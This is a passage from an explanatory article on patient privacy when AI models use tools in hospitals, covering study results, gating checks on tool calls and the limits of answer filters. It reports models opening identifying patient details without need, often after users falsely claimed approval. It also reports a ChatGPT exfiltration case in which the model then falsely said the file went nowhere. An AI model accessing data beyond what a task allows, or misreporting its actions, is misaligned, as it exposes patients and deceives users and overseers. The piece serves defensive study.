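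Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 never opened patient details unnecessarily. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials without a privacy rule and in none under the two strictest rules. The other three models did so in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials even under the strictest rule. Users misled those three most often by falsely claiming that the access had been approved. With some rule in place, the three models opened the details in 43% to 76% of trials after that claim, compared with about 1% or less after a plain request. Opening the details did not make the answers more complete overall.

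Stricter rules also had a drawback, because under one of them Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the calls that a task required.

Results were better with a gate, a separate check that decides before the tool runs whether the task needs the identifying details. The researchers tested three gates on the tool calls proposed by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Who checks the call | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
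|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| A different model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule was bound to score perfectly because the researchers labeled the tasks using the same criterion, which all three gates were given in writing. In a hospital, the type of task is often clear from the button a doctor clicks, so a fixed rule may be enough for a drafting tool. An open chat window needs a model to assess the request, which adds another system that processes patient data. The study tested only misleading requests from users, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work against instructions hidden in a record.

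Goh and colleagues recommend a similar check on every tool call and a clinician's approval for changes to the record. They also advise keeping a chatbot's memory separate for each logged-in user, because researchers have used injected text to extract earlier conversations.

### What a filter on the answers misses

Hospitals may prefer to use software that scans each answer for names, record numbers or listed diagnoses, which catches the simplest leaks. In the study by Lee and colleagues, however, such a filter would have missed between 48% and 93% of the calls that the three weaker models made to the identifying details under the strictest rule, because the details never appeared in the answer. Only a log of the tool calls would show that a model had opened patients' details without a reason, and the researchers recommend recording the purpose of each call.

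A filter can also miss facts that the answer implies. If it blocks "HIV" but lets through the names of Ms Marsh's antiretroviral drugs, a pharmacist can work out the diagnosis. Even if it blocks the drug names too, an answer that mentions her regular viral-load tests can still reveal the diagnosis. The filter would need to account for what a particular reader could infer, which depends on what that reader already knows.

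Patient data may also leak without appearing in the model's answer. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), Check Point Research built a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results with a name on them. The program sent the name and the model's medical assessment to the researchers' server, hidden in website address lookups. The user saw an ordinary medical answer and no warning. When asked, ChatGPT replied that the file had not been sent anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and had fixed it by 20 February 2026. Filtering the model's answers would not have stopped the leak, but blocking outgoing connections from ChatGPT's server, including address lookups, would have.
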